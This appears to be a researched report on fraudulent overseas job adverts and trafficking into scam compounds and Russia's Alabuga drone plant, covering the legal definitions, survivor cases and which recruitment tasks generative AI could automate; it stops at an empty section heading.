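# Generative AI in fraudulent overseas job advertising and the multilingual recruitment of migrant workers

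## When does a false job offer become human trafficking?

Deceptive recruitment means obtaining a person's consent through false statements about the job, the employer, the pay, the place or the worker's legal status. Migrants are especially vulnerable to it because few can visit the workplace or meet the employer before committing. Some lose a deposit, while others end up in forced labour, for example on a fishing boat or in a scam compound, a guarded site where workers, many of them trafficking victims, run online fraud. Any of these outcomes can start with a false advert, which generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request) can write and translate in seconds.

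The main kind of generative AI discussed here is the language model, a program that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. It computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Further training makes it follow instructions and hold a conversation. Because the training text spans many languages, the same program can draft a letter in English, translate it into Bengali and answer a reader's questions about it, though usually less well in languages with little written material online. The calculation does not check whether a job described in the text exists. *New Frontiers* (2024), by the OSCE and the Regional Support Office of the Bali Process, traces the technology to the transformer, a design that Google scientists published in 2017. The technology reached the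 general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Many developers run their models on their own servers, where they can see the requests, but anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3 of April 2024, and run it without the developer seeing its use.

### The Palermo definition

Until 2000 international law had no agreed definition of trafficking. The United Nations' *Protocol to Prevent, Suppress and Punish Trafficking in Persons* (2000), usually called the Palermo Protocol after the city where it opened for signature, supplied one, and states have widely adopted it. For an adult victim it has three elements, and a case needs at least one item from each:

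- an act: recruiting, transporting, transferring, harbouring or receiving a person;
- a means: force or the threat of it, other coercion, abduction, fraud, deception, abuse of power or of a position of vulnerability, or payment to someone who controls the person;
- a purpose: exploitation, which covers at least sexual exploitation, forced labour, slavery and similar practices, servitude and the removal of organs.

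For a child, meaning anyone under 18, the act and the purpose are enough.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) makes explicit in its *Legislative Guide for the Protocol to Prevent, Suppress and Punish Trafficking* (2021) that the definition of trafficking does not require movement. Any one of the five acts is enough, and recruitment can take place through advertisements or online. National offences must also cover a recruiter who works alone and a victim who never crosses a border. UNODC notes that deception often concerns the nature of the job, its location, the end employer, the living and working conditions or the worker's legal status in the destination country, which are the things a job advert describes.

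An invented case, modelled on UN News' *Forced online scams*, a July 2026 report on an alert by the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN's migration agency, shows how the elements fit together. A graduate in Kenya with good English sees a social media advert for an ordinary office job in South-East Asia. The recruiter supplies workers to a scam compound and knows that guards there will lock her in, take her passport and phone, and force her to defraud strangers. She accepts the offer. The next day, before she has bought a ticket, police arrest the recruiter.

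Under the Protocol's definition, the recruiter has already committed trafficking. The act is recruitment, the means is deception through the advert and the messages that followed, and the purpose is forced labour, which the recruiter knew about. The *Legislative Guide* is clear that the offence requires a purpose to exploit but no actual exploitation, that knowledge can be enough, and that the accused need not be the person who does the exploiting. If the graduate had travelled, the compound's managers would have added further acts (harbouring, receipt) and means (force, confinement), making the case easier to prove. Before departure, there may be little evidence of purpose beyond the recruiter's dealings with the compound.

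An advert that nobody has answered is a weaker case of trafficking, because it has not yet recruited anyone. But Article 5 of the Palermo Protocol requires states to criminalise attempts, as far as their legal systems allow, as well as the conduct of accomplices and organisers. Someone who writes or translates the advert knowing that applicants will be exploited could therefore be liable.

The graduate's acceptance of the job does not help the recruiter, because Article 3(b) makes a victim's consent to the intended exploitation irrelevant once the trafficker has used any of the listed means. This rule hardly matters at the start, when she has agreed to a different job altogether, but it becomes important later. If she signs a paper agreeing to stay after two weeks in the compound, or stops asking to leave, a defence lawyer will cite that as consent, but it is still irrelevant under the Protocol.

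UNODC's issue paper *The International Legal Definition of Trafficking in Persons* (2018) examines the origins of this rule on consent, drawing on the drafting records and surveys of national practice. Negotiators feared that accused traffickers would rely first on consent as a defence, particularly where the victim had agreed at some point to migrate for work. Practitioners in the 12 countries that UNODC surveyed on consent supported the rule but found it hard to apply, since in a crime such as theft the owner's consent means that there was no offence. Apparent consent still influenced which cases police investigated, which charges prosecutors brought and how heavily courts punished. Deception causes less difficulty than abuse of vulnerability, because a false statement plainly undermines the agreement it produced. UNODC also warns officials against applying the rule so rigidly that they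 treat as trafficking something that is not, and disregard a choice that an adult was entitled to make. A person who knew from the beginning that the work was online fraud, got the terms they expected and could leave at will is not a trafficking victim on these facts. Someone who knew about the fraud but not that they would be locked in may well be one, because they were deceived about the conditions.

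### Forced labour, fees and debt

Forced labour is the purpose on the Protocol's list that most concerns job adverts. A 1930 convention of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, defines it as work that someone exacts from a person under threat of a penalty and that the person has not offered to do voluntarily. The penalty need not be a legal one. The handbook *Forced labour and human trafficking* includes threats, violence, confinement and the retention of identity documents. The work can also be illegal, and UNODC's *Legislative Guide* gives begging and drug cultivation as examples.

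Running scams under guard fits this reading. Specialists call it forced criminality, meaning exploitation in which traffickers make victims commit crimes. UN member states did not agree on a shared understanding of the term until June 2026, according to ICAT's *Forced into Crime* (2026), a joint statement by UN bodies and other international organisations. The statement also criticises authorities for too often arresting, prosecuting or deporting victims for offences that traffickers forced them to commit.

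Forced labour and trafficking overlap but are not the same. For example, forced prison labour may not be trafficking, and trafficking for organ removal involves no labour.

Many migrants reach a coercive job already owing money for recruitment fees. A recruitment fee is any charge or related cost of being hired that a recruiter or employer passes on to the worker. The ILO's *General principles and operational guidelines for fair recruitment* (2019) include the agency's own charge, as well as any medical tests, insurance, skills tests, training, equipment, travel, lodging, and paperwork for passports, visas and permits that the employer or recruiter requires. Fees deducted from wages later are included along with those paid up front. The ILO holds that workers should not pay any of these fees or costs.

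The guidelines are not binding, however, and they let national authorities make exceptions for certain workers and services if the worker learns of the cost before accepting the job. A fee alone is therefore poor evidence of trafficking. The ILO does, however, treat bribes, bonds and undisclosed or inflated charges as illegitimate everywhere.

Debt bondage means keeping a person in a job through a debt whose size or terms the employer controls. Suppose a worker arrives owing $3,000 and earns $500 a month. The employer deducts $350 for food and a bunk and another $200 in fines, so the debt grows by $50 every month and the worker can never pay it off. If the employer also threatens anyone who tries to leave before paying, the arrangement has become forced labour, even if the payslip records every deduction.

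Contract substitution means replacing the agreed contract with a worse one after the worker has committed or arrived. It works because the worker has by then left their old job, spent their savings and perhaps borrowed for the journey, which makes it hard to refuse. Substitution may only lead to a badly paid job, but it can also expose a recruiter's deception.

### The lawful route

Outsiders find it hard to tell lawful labour migration from the fraudulent kind because both involve adverts, agents, fees and paperwork. Procedures differ by country, but the ILO guidelines broadly describe how the recruitment process should work.

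A legitimate job offer starts with an employer whom the worker can identify, who legally exists in the country where the work will take place and who has a real vacancy there. The employer hires directly or through a recruiter, which may be a public employment service or a private agency. Governments should license or register private agencies and let workers check both the agency and the offer. Subagents, the local intermediaries who often make the first contact with a jobseeker, are also recruiters and should follow the same rules. The ILO's definition of recruitment begins with advertising, so the duty not to deceive applies from the first advertisement.

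The worker should next receive a written contract, well before departure, in a language they understand. It should state the place, tasks and terms of the job and be enforceable in the destination country. The worker then obtains a work visa or permit and, in many countries of origin, a pre-departure clearance, in which officials check the worker's papers before allowing them to leave. Many workers also attend an orientation course. Travel on a tourist visa skips some of these steps, and IOM treats it as a warning sign. After arrival, the worker keeps their passport and contract and can resign or go home without the employer's permission.

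Much honest recruitment falls short of this. An agency may charge a fee that local law allows, or an employer may send the contract late. The chain provides facts that someone other than the recruiter can confirm.

### Four things that people confuse

Reports of "fake jobs" mix together at least four different situations.

The simplest form of job-offer fraud is theft of fees or identity data. No job exists, and the fraudster wants only what applicants hand over at the start, such as a visa deposit, a passport scan or bank details. The victims lose money or have their identity misused, but they stay at home. The advert may match a trafficker's word for word, since both deceive people about a job, but the thief does not act for the purpose of exploitation. The case becomes trafficking if the fraudster means to deliver applicants to an exploiter, or knows that a partner will do so. An investigator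 would look for evidence of this in onward travel arrangements and payments per recruit, since the text of the advert would rarely show it.

A task scam offers pay for trivial online tasks and then makes the victim pay to withdraw the supposed earnings. The tasks resemble work, so the scam can be confused with forced labour, but the victim can stop at any time and the fraudster takes money rather than labour. It would become trafficking if the fraudsters began to extract labour by threats, even if the victim never travelled, or recruited the victim for an exploitative job elsewhere. The person sending the messages may already be a trafficking victim if they are working under guard in a compound.

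A job with long hours, low pay and a crowded dormitory can still be lawful if the recruiter told the truth and the worker can leave. UNODC describes exploitation as a continuum from legally and socially acceptable advantage-taking to slavery. Forced labour is close to slavery on this continuum. Failure to pay the minimum wage is near the mild end, where conduct may already be unlawful but is a matter for labour law. UNODC concedes in the *Legislative Guide* that the line between criminal exploitation and bad working conditions is difficult to draw in practice.

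A bad job moves closer to trafficking when the employer locks away workers' passports, threatens to report them to the immigration police, or uses a debt to stop them from leaving. This can apply even if the job began honestly, because "receipt" of a person can cover a workplace that turns from acceptable to coercive. Deception by the recruiter is not enough on its own. A recruiter who exaggerates the wage for an ordinary factory job has used deception, but without the purpose of exploitation the wrong is fraud or a breach of recruitment law.

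Trafficking, the fourth situation, requires the act, the means and the purpose together. A suspected case is probably a labour dispute instead if the recruiter described the job accurately and the workers hold their own papers and can resign.

### How many people are affected

No global count exists of people led into trafficking by a false job advert, so the available figures measure only related things. The ILO, IOM and the human rights group Walk Free estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, or 3.5 in every thousand people alive (UN News, 2022; ILO, *Global Facts and Figures on Forced Labour*, 2022). This estimate includes everyone in forced labour, however they got there. Migrants make up around 5% of the world's workforce and 15% of the adults in forced labour, which makes them three times as likely as other workers to be in it. The ILO's most recent data were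 still from 2021 when it estimated in 2024 that forced labour generates $236 billion a year in illegal profits (Africanews, 2024).

The newest figures on scam compounds come from IOM's alert of 28 July 2026. IOM's director general, Amy Pope, said victims had come from over 80 countries. From 2022 to 2025 the agency helped over 3,500 people in South-East Asia whom traffickers had forced to commit crimes. Those it assisted came from 39 countries, with the largest numbers from Indonesia, India, Sri Lanka, Ethiopia, Kenya and Bangladesh.

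Estimates of the total are much less reliable. IOM's press release, reproduced in Island Times' *Trapped behind the scam* (2026), says that criminal networks have trafficked hundreds of thousands of people into online scams. UN News reported hundreds of thousands "every year", which the release does not support. A Reuters story on the same briefing, The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026), reports that as many as 300,000 people work in scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, but attributes to IOM a figure of only tens of thousands of trafficking victims. The figures may differ partly because one covers the whole workforce and the other only those who were deceived or coerced, but none of the three accounts explains how the people were counted. The figure of 3,500 is more reliable because it counts people IOM helped, but it therefore leaves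 out everyone still in the scam centres and everyone who got home without IOM's help.

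## How do recruiters deceive migrants into exploitation abroad?

Deceptive recruitment usually happens in small steps. The jobseeker agrees to a phone call, then an interview, a flight and a car journey, and has to believe something slightly different at each step. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with survivors and police investigations, which cover only people who got out or whose families complained. Survivors could seldom tell whether a recruiter had used AI, and the steps would look much the same with or without it.

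### A job in Bangkok

A 36-year-old woman in the Korba district of Chhattisgarh, a state in central India, saw a social media advert for an office assistant job in Bangkok paying 30,000 baht (about 86,000 rupees) a month. She rang the number and spoke to a woman from the neighbouring state of Maharashtra. The Hindi daily Nai Dunia (2026) reports the police account of what followed.

In April 2025 she travelled to Mumbai, where the woman from Maharashtra met her and flew with her to Bangkok. Police allege that the woman handed her over to a trafficking gang there and went home alone. Gang members drove her to KK Park, a scam compound in Myanmar, took her passport and held her for 17 months. They abused her and made her use fake social media accounts to defraud people through bogus trading and investment schemes.

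The Indian embassy, the foreign ministry and authorities in the region arranged her release, and she returned to India on 31 August 2026. After she complained to the police, they arrested the alleged escort, a 35-year-old woman who has not been convicted. Investigators have found that gang members used false identity papers and phone numbers. They are still trying to establish whether the gang paid the escort and how many other people it targeted. Vimal Pathak, the officer in charge, says few jobseekers would agree to go to Myanmar, which is under military rule, so the gangs advertise work in Thailand and then move people on by road.

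On 26 November 2026 the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), part of the home ministry, used a very similar case to warn jobseekers. According to The Asian Age's *I4C Warns of Social Media Job Scams Luring Indians Into Myanmar* (2026), a woman from Chhattisgarh answered a Facebook advert for work in Bangkok, ended up in Myanmar without her passport and had to take part in investment scams. She is probably the same woman, but I4C did not name her, and it mentions a rescue during a raid, whereas Nai Dunia describes coordination through the embassy. The Asian Age's summary of the alert also does not mention the escort who the police believe sat beside her on the plane. A reader would therefore conclude that the advert alone had been enough.

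Cases like hers are common in India. The government told parliament that its missions had rescued 1,300 Indians from Cambodia, 1,501 from Laos and 1,594 from Myanmar in 2025.

### From the advert to the airport

Amnesty International's *I Was Someone Else's Property* (2025) is the most detailed study of how scam compounds recruit. Amnesty interviewed 58 survivors of compounds in Cambodia between September 2023 and May 2025. Of these, 24 were Thai, 20 were Chinese and only one came from Africa, so the proportions the study reports may not hold for other nationalities.

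Recruiters first need people who could plausibly qualify for the job on offer. Compounds want workers who can type fast and write to strangers in English or Chinese, and an advert that an Ethiopian survivor showed to Amnesty listed these skills. Applicants could have any degree and be aged 18 to 35. According to a police alert cited in *Lured, Trapped, Tortured* (Sharma, 2025), most Indian victims are between 20 and 30. Targets have to believe that a foreign company would want them, which is not hard for young graduates with good English.

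The advert also has to look like an ordinary vacancy. Amnesty found that recruiters posted on Facebook, Instagram and job websites. The adverts were nearly always vague and often offered unusually high salaries. Some were for work in bars, restaurants and casinos, and others were for engineers, administrators and professional gamers. Recruiters also explained why the job existed. A Taiwanese man whom Amnesty calls Chao had sent his CV to a recruitment site, and a recruiter told him that Cambodia, as a developing country, would probably need engineers with computer skills. Chao bought a ticket after thinking about it for a while.

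Amnesty writes that almost all of its interviewees reported deceptive job adverts, but the footnote to that sentence lists 39 of the 58, including the two who knew beforehand that they would be working in scams. "Most" would be a safer word, though adverts clearly play a large part in recruitment for the compounds.

Recruiters talk privately with people who answer their adverts, often on WhatsApp or Telegram. Hindustan Times' *₹70,000 salary, Bangkok job bait, then torture* follows a 24-year-old graphic designer from Beed, in Maharashtra, who saw a Facebook advert for a job in Bangkok on 1 June. He contacted the advertiser on WhatsApp, completed the paperwork and flew out on 4 June, which left him three days to check whether the advertiser represented a real employer. The next day he told his wife that he had doubts about the place, and the day after that he said strangers had driven him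 to the Myanmar border. Police say that middlemen use these chats to ask about salary expectations and assess each person's skills.

Many recruiters also hold an interview. India Today NE's *MEA issues advisory for Indians travelling to Laos, Cambodia* reported in May 2024 that the Indian embassy in Cambodia had warned of agents who conduct superficial interviews and typing tests. India's Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) alleges that one recruiter interviewed two men from Rajasthan over Telegram before sending them to Bangkok, according to The Indian Express' *CBI chargesheet in 'cyber slavery' case*. Some recruiters put in far more effort. Adam, another of Amnesty's interviewees, had two interviews, one in person at an office in Kuala Lumpur, and said this made the company seem legitimate. An interview probably also makes applicants worry about passing, which leads them to assume that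 the employer is real.

The next step is the ticket and the visa. In most of Amnesty's cases recruiters paid for the journey, which suggests to the applicant that the employer has money and is serious. The recruiter in the CBI case allegedly told the two men that their travel costs would be refunded once they started work. Other recruiters charge a fee instead, and a worker who has paid a large one has a strong reason to travel. The alert reported by Sharma puts the fee at 50,000 to 200,000 rupees for jobs in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. Deccan Chronicle's *Chhattisgarh man sent to Laos for 'cyber slavery'* reports that three people behind a fake Mumbai consultancy took 200,000 rupees from a man for a job as a computer operator.

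Recruiters often send migrants abroad on the wrong visa. In ETV Bharat's *Lured, Tortured And Starved* (2026), Indians who had returned from Myanmar to Andhra Pradesh said that local agents had sent some of them a tourist visa with their ticket. The traveller has to believe that the company will sort out the papers later. But according to the embassy's advisory, a visa on arrival in Thailand or Laos does not permit employment, and Laos will not issue Indians a work permit on one. In the CBI case, the foreign ministry told investigators that the recruiter himself had never held the registration certificate that Indian law requires of recruiting agents.

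### Friends, relatives and earlier victims

Some people never see an advert, or see one only after someone they trust has mentioned the job. *False Job Offers and Human Trafficking*, Lateef's article for the anti-trafficking charity The Exodus Road, describes a study of 430 victims of sex trafficking in Turkey. Traffickers had recruited 72% of them in their home countries, and 73% of that group had received a false job promise. One Russian woman had answered a small newspaper advert. Another woman had heard about well-paid translation work from a childhood friend in Kyrgyzstan, who arranged her passport and ticket and travelled with her. The study counts both as false job promises, so the 73% figure doesn't show how many people saw an advert.

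Newer figures have the same problem. Lateef writes that false job promises were the most common recruitment method among traffickers whom police arrested with the charity's help in 2025, but doesn't give the number of cases or separate strangers from acquaintances. Amnesty gives no figure for referrals in its account of recruitment. Lateef also cites research on victims in Peru who were recruited between the ages of 11 and 17, in which the false offer could come from an uncle, a neighbour or a stranger. The many stories about Facebook adverts are not evidence that friends and relatives matter less, because police and journalists can find an advert, whereas a private conversation leaves no trace and a survivor may not want to report a relative.

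A friend's offer is persuasive because the jobseeker already knows and trusts the recruiter, which makes much of the work of the earlier stages unnecessary. A friend can also ease worries about the journey, as two conversations in Kyrgyzstan illustrate. *Кыздарды согушка дрон жасоого тартып жатат*, by Azattyk, the Kyrgyz service of Radio Free Europe, describes both. They concerned Alabuga Start, a Russian programme that brings young foreign women to an industrial zone where workers assemble attack drones. In a group chat, parents asked who would travel with their children. The organisers replied that nobody would, but that they would buy the tickets and meet the children on arrival. One mother, whose 16-year-old daughter had already passed the selection game, began to wonder who she was sending her child to. A recruiter who was also from Kyrgyzstan later gave a much warmer answer to a reporter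 posing as a student, offering to come and travel together, send photographs of the dormitory and pass on the phone numbers of women already working there.

Not everyone who passes on an offer is lying. Capital Ethiopia (2025), in an article that defends Alabuga Start, quotes a 20-year-old from Cameroon who heard about the programme from her sister and was pleased with it. If the sister believed what she said, she did not deceive anyone, even if others who followed the same advice had a much worse time. Other go-betweens knowingly mislead applicants and take a commission. Others are forced to recruit. Some survivors told Amnesty that their job inside the compound was to find more workers online. An applicant who asks to speak to a current employee may therefore reach a captive who is being watched by a manager.

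Organised networks combine these methods. In June 2026 the CBI arrested a man who, it says, managed sub-agents across India from an office inside a compound near the Thai border. It says the compound's operators paid him in cryptocurrency. IANS's *Cyber slavery* (2026) reports that a second man arranged transport from Bangkok to Mae Sot, the Thai town from which victims crossed into Myanmar. A jobseeker would have met only the sub-agent, who might well live nearby.

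### After the flight

Once the journey has begun, the recruiter depends less and less on the migrant believing the offer. Haoyu, a 16-year-old Chinese boy, had applied for a summer factory job in China because his grandfather was ill and his mother needed money. Once he was in the car, the driver told him the job had moved. Traffickers then took his phone and put him on a speedboat to Vietnam, and two days later he was in a Cambodian compound. Bao, a 37-year-old who had accepted a construction job in southern China, climbed over a mesh fence because traffickers told him to. He was not sure he had left the country until someone in the compound told him.

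Of Amnesty's 58 interviewees, 48 entered Cambodia away from official crossings, often at night through jungle, rivers or rice fields. Nine had tickets from recruiters and went through immigration control. An unofficial crossing avoids border officials and gives traffickers a way to threaten migrants. A person without a passport stamp or a working phone may well think that going to the police is more dangerous than staying in the car, even if they no longer believe in the job.

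When migrants arrive, compound managers take their passports and phones and tell them they owe a debt. Amnesty found that managers who had paid for transport told survivors to work off the cost, even though the advert had offered a free ticket. Hongxi, a 19-year-old from China, learned that the compound had bought him for $4,500 and that he now owed his manager this sum. Chao could work for two years or pay $30,000. Of the 58 survivors, 32 said that traffickers had sold them into a compound, that they had seen others sold, or that managers had threatened to sell them. Two survivors said their debts grew arbitrarily, so working hard did not bring them closer to release.

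Some managers keep up the appearance of a job for longer. The returnees in Andhra Pradesh said their managers withheld pay for the first three months, calling this "training", and later blamed poor performance for paying them nothing. Those who asked to leave were told to pay 2 million rupees. In ETV Bharat's *Alwar Youth Recounts Myanmar Cyber Slavery Horror, Was Promised Well-Paying Job Abroad* (2026), a young man from Rajasthan says he had to sign a one-year contract before he learned the work was online fraud. Unusually, his agents had told him from the start that the job was in Myanmar.

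The outcomes vary more than the word "slavery" suggests. The man who paid 200,000 rupees for a job in Laos refused to take part in fraud, and his employers sent him home after four or five days. Daniel, one of two Amnesty interviewees who knew about the scams, had been freed from one compound but chose to work in another because he could not find a job at home. For some months he earned money and could come and go, but then his boss sold him to a compound where he was locked in. Amnesty still counts him as a trafficking victim.

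### When the job exists but the terms are false

A call to the supposed employer in Bangkok might have exposed many of the compound offers. It would have been less useful to a 29-year-old woman from Jharkhand, in eastern India, who went to Oman as a domestic worker in March 2026, because the household and the work were real. A local agent had promised her 25,000 rupees a month and said she could come home whenever she liked.

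Her account in *Locked up, passport taken* (Tigga) shows how one broken promise led to the next. The agent told her to say at Mumbai airport that she was visiting an aunt. This hid the purpose of her trip from officials and may also have made her feel that she was breaking the rules herself. In Muscat, the placement office took her passport, identity card and phone. Her first employer overworked her and fed her leftovers. When she fell ill and asked to leave, the agent demanded 160,000 rupees for her release, more than six months of the promised salary. Her sister borrowed money for a return ticket, but the placement office moved her to another household instead.

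She fled in May. She said an Omani woman who offered to help then kept her for nearly four months and made her work around the clock for 10,000 rupees a month. Her relatives paid 300 rials, about 74,000 rupees, to get her passport back. In September the woman accused her of robbery and prostitution and handed her over to the authorities, who detained her for two months. A priest from her home district had meanwhile alerted Jharkhand's migrant workers' control room, which worked with the embassy to bring her home in November.

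This single case cannot show how often Gulf employers behave this way, but it does show why the agent's first lie can be small. A domestic worker lives in her employer's house, and under Oman's system a sponsor may be holding her passport, so the agent only has to persuade her that the terms are fixed and that she can leave. He does not need to invent a company or smuggle her across a border.

Employers can also keep workers from leaving by owing them money. Antislavery Usable Past, a collection of survivors' narratives, includes the account of a 38-year-old Belarusian who paid a recruiter and agreed to work as a builder in Russia for three years. His employer withheld half of his salary until the end of the contract, so he could no more afford to leave than a worker in debt could. Migrant builders also complained of withheld pay in *Race to the Bottom* (2013), a Human Rights Watch report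 on preparations for the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, which drew on interviews with 66 of them and is excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Some employers had kept passports and work permits, and others had given no contract or had ignored its terms. Lateef mentions that farm work has a reputation for a similar pattern but gives no case.

In these jobs, recruiters therefore mainly have to hide the true pay, the hours and any limits on the worker's freedom to resign. Workers cannot easily check any of these before leaving home, which gives recruiters ample opportunity for contract substitution.

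### Alabuga Start

The Alabuga Special Economic Zone, a large industrial site in Tatarstan about 1,000 km east of Moscow, is Russia's main producer of the Shahed attack drones it launches at Ukraine. The Alabuga Start programme has recruited women to work there since 2023, mostly between 18 and 22. The programme began in Africa and later expanded to as many as 85 countries, according to *New report explores misleading recruitment and labour exploitation in Russia's drone industry* (2025) by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), a research organisation in Geneva.

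Unlike a scam compound's offer, this one is almost entirely genuine. The employer has an address, and the job comes with a salary and a dormitory. Associated Press' *Africans recruited to work in Russia say they were duped* found in 2024 that education ministries in Uganda and Ethiopia had promoted the programme, as had a South African influencer with almost 800,000 followers. In Kyrgyzstan, the rector of Talas State University shared an advert offering 15 places for his region, then removed it half an hour later when a member of parliament told him that the company was under sanctions. An applicant who checked carefully would have found plenty of reassurance, but the recruitment material left out the important fact of what the factory made.

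Recruiters encouraged applicants to see the job as a place on a selective training scheme. Applicants had to complete a computer game and learn 100 Russian words, including "factory" and "to hook", the Associated Press reported. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga SEZ Foreign Outreach and Student Exploitation Report* (2024) says that the promised salary was twice the average in the women's home countries. Some believed that they were joining a work-study programme, according to GI-TOC's *Who is making Russia's drones?*. The Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal reported that a Moroccan recruit had to record a video confirming that she had read the terms, although nobody had explained them to her in detail.

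The Associated Press spoke to about six women. Some said they learned only after arriving that they would be building drones, and one described a caustic coating that left small holes in her cheeks. Four worked shifts of up to 12 hours. One said her employer deducted her airfare, accommodation, medical care and language classes from her wages, which left her struggling to pay for the bus. But one of the women loved the work and found it well paid, and two kitchen workers would put up with the wages if they could support their families. About six people cannot represent a workforce of hundreds, and managers were monitoring at least some of the conversations.

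The defence of Alabuga in Capital Ethiopia is that no dishonest recruiter would provide a free ticket, medical insurance, a translator to meet each woman at the airport and a starting salary of $541 to $681 a month. This is a reasonable argument against comparing Alabuga to a scam compound, but it does not answer the complaint about drones, and the claim of a free ticket is hard to reconcile with the account of a worker whose airfare was deducted from their wages.

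A newer investigation describes how the job changes after arrival. UNIAN's *Росія обманом завербувала десятки африканок для виробництва "Шахедів"* reported in November 2026 that the Ukrainian Security & Cooperation Centre, working with Fox News, had obtained internal documents identifying about 50 workers, ten Russian recruiters and two African go-betweens. According to the centre's researchers, cited in LBC's *Putin's secret recruitment network exposed as young African women lured to Russia*, some women learn on arrival that they lack the education required for the job they wanted and are then offered low-skilled industrial work. A woman who cannot pay for a flight home can hardly refuse. The investigators come from Ukraine, which Shahed drones attack, and 24 Kanal's *Після школи на завод* notes that nobody has independently confirmed the role of the two suspected go-betweens. However, the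 change of job is consistent with what women told Associated Press two years earlier.

Whether this is trafficking depends partly on what each woman knew, which may differ from one to another. A woman who had read about Alabuga in the news and went anyway is in a different position from one who expected a hotel job. The Associated Press found that by 2024 newer posts emphasised that the scheme was not educational, and in May 2026 the recruiter who spoke to Azattyk's reporter said openly that women could choose whether to work on drones. The programme's website, though, still listed mainly cleaning and service jobs and did not mention military production.

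Another question is whether a recruit can leave. The Associated Press heard that some women had left but could not verify it. In January 2026, a former promoter of the programme said in The Standard's *Why African women are escaping from Russia's Shahed drone maker Alabuga* that some had escaped, while only a few of the hundreds who went had returned home. Part of the reason is that many of the two-year contracts would still be running. Recruits have also described constant surveillance and, in The Namibian's *Russian firm recruits young African women, also from SA, to build drones*, non-disclosure agreements about their work.

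In a report excerpted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), GI-TOC finds that Alabuga Start meets "several of the conditions" for human trafficking and calls its combination of deceptive recruitment and repressive conditions a form of fraudulent exploitation. A spokesperson for the UN human rights office told Associated Press that the programme could be trafficking if the recruitment was fraudulent and the purpose was exploitation. Britain, which accused the programme of fraud, imposed sanctions in May 2026 on seven people and organisations linked to it, but Ghana's labour minister signed an agreement with Alabuga at the end of October to send it workers.

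## Which recruitment tasks can generative AI take over?

Recruiters for scam compounds write adverts, answer messages and send documents, and generative AI can take over much of this work. The rest of the job depends on people who drive, meet arrivals at airports and have contacts among border guards. Automating the written work therefore leads to more trafficking only if that work was limiting recruitment.

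### The OSCE and Bali Process framework

In November 2024, the OSCE and the Regional Support Office of the Bali Process published the policy brief *New Frontiers*, the first systematic attempt to match AI's abilities to the stages of trafficking. The OSCE is a security organisation of 57 states in Europe, Central Asia and North America. The Bali Process is a forum on people smuggling and trafficking whose members are mostly in the Asia-Pacific.

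The two organisations describe three capabilities. Real-time translation of text and speech helps traffickers recruit people and later manipulate them. Generated adverts, articles and personas (invented people with a name, a history and a social media profile) make an offer more believable. Deepfakes, meaning images or recordings that AI has created or altered, can also support a false offer. The organisations link only deepfakes to transporting victims, because deepfakes include forged visas and passports.

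A trafficker can use any of these by hand or build them into an automated system. Copying a translated message from a chatbot into WhatsApp takes no special skill. In 2024 it took a great deal of skill to build software that searches social networks for likely victims, contacts them and keeps up the conversation. The two organisations expected this to become easier and cheaper.

Most of this was a forecast. The graphs of falling cost and skill contain no data, and the source for the claim about copied-and-pasted translations is a CBS News report on internet fraud and romance scams. The Regional Support Office of the Bali Process described criminal groups' use of AI as limited in its account of the launch, *New RSO and OSCE report aims to initiate inter-regional conversation* (2024). The framework is still a useful list of tasks, but it covers little of the work that people still do.

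### Writing and adapting the offer

Anyone who wrote the language well could already produce a false advert quickly and cheaply, or copy a genuine vacancy. The adverts that Amnesty International collected were nearly always vague but attracted applicants anyway. In *Emerging Technology and Labour Exploitation*, a briefing for Britain's labour-abuse authority, Pandya and Storm (2026) expect cheaper fake adverts to increase the risk of large recruitment scams. A language model saves little on any single advert, though. Its main advantage is variety, since it can produce twenty versions almost as quickly as one, each for a different job or town.

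With generative AI, recruiters need less knowledge to adapt an offer to a country or a trade. An advert for hospital nurses has to name the right qualifications, offer a believable salary and use the words that nurses use. A recruiter who had never worked in a hospital would once have needed help from someone who had, but a model supplies most of this in seconds. The OSCE and the Regional Support Office of the Bali Process therefore think that well-educated professionals could become targets too. The model may get a current wage or a licensing rule wrong, which an experienced nurse could notice. Compound recruiters mostly ask for typing and English, so they have less jargon to get right.

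Somebody still has to distribute the advert, which takes social media accounts, money for advertising or a person others listen to. When a university rector in Kyrgyzstan shared the Alabuga Start advert, his position gave it credibility that better wording could not have provided.

### Pictures, papers and invented employers

Image generators can produce in minutes the photographs and forged documents that fraudulent recruiters use. Recruiters used to steal or buy photographs of dormitories and smiling employees. Forging a convincing contract or visa took more work, usually by someone with graphics software and a genuine example to copy. Pandya and Storm warn that AI can make convincing identity papers, payslips and visas, but they know of no public case of its use in cross-border scams against migrant workers.

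Whether a forged visa works depends largely on who looks at it. A jobseeker who has never seen a work visa may accept a picture of one on a phone, whereas a border officer can inspect the passport and may be able to look the visa up. Recruiters have other ways to get past the officer, such as a real tourist visa, a bribe or a path through the jungle, and AI provides none of these. A dishonest employer with a real sponsorship licence can bring workers in on real visas, so it has little need for AI forgeries. Pandya and Storm describe migrants in the British care sector who came through the official visa-sponsorship scheme and then faced illegal fees, withheld work or a job that did not exist. The British government has revoked nearly 2,000 sponsorship licences for rule-breaking.

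To invent an employer, criminals need a website, some staff and people who will vouch for the company. They could already buy parts of this cheaply. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds, most of them trafficking survivors. One said that a copy of an investment website, including its source code, cost a little over $200. A fake recruitment agency's site probably costs no more.

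AI contributes more to fake testimonials. The OSCE and the Regional Support Office of the Bali Process use the term "astroturfing" for creating many false personas who post about an employer and reply to each other, so that the company appears to have satisfied staff. A model can write for dozens of these personas, while a person working by hand can run only a few before their stories start to conflict.

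Generative AI cannot rent or staff an office. Gajitos reports in *What Filipinos need to know before accepting work abroad offers online* that the Philippine Department of Migrant Workers has warned that neither a physical office nor the involvement of foreigners makes a recruiter legal. The department presumably issued the warning because applicants find both reassuring. Adam, the Amnesty interviewee who attended a job interview at an office in Kuala Lumpur, found them reassuring. If jobseekers learn to distrust websites and reviews, offices and personal introductions may matter even more to recruiters.

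### Keeping the conversation going

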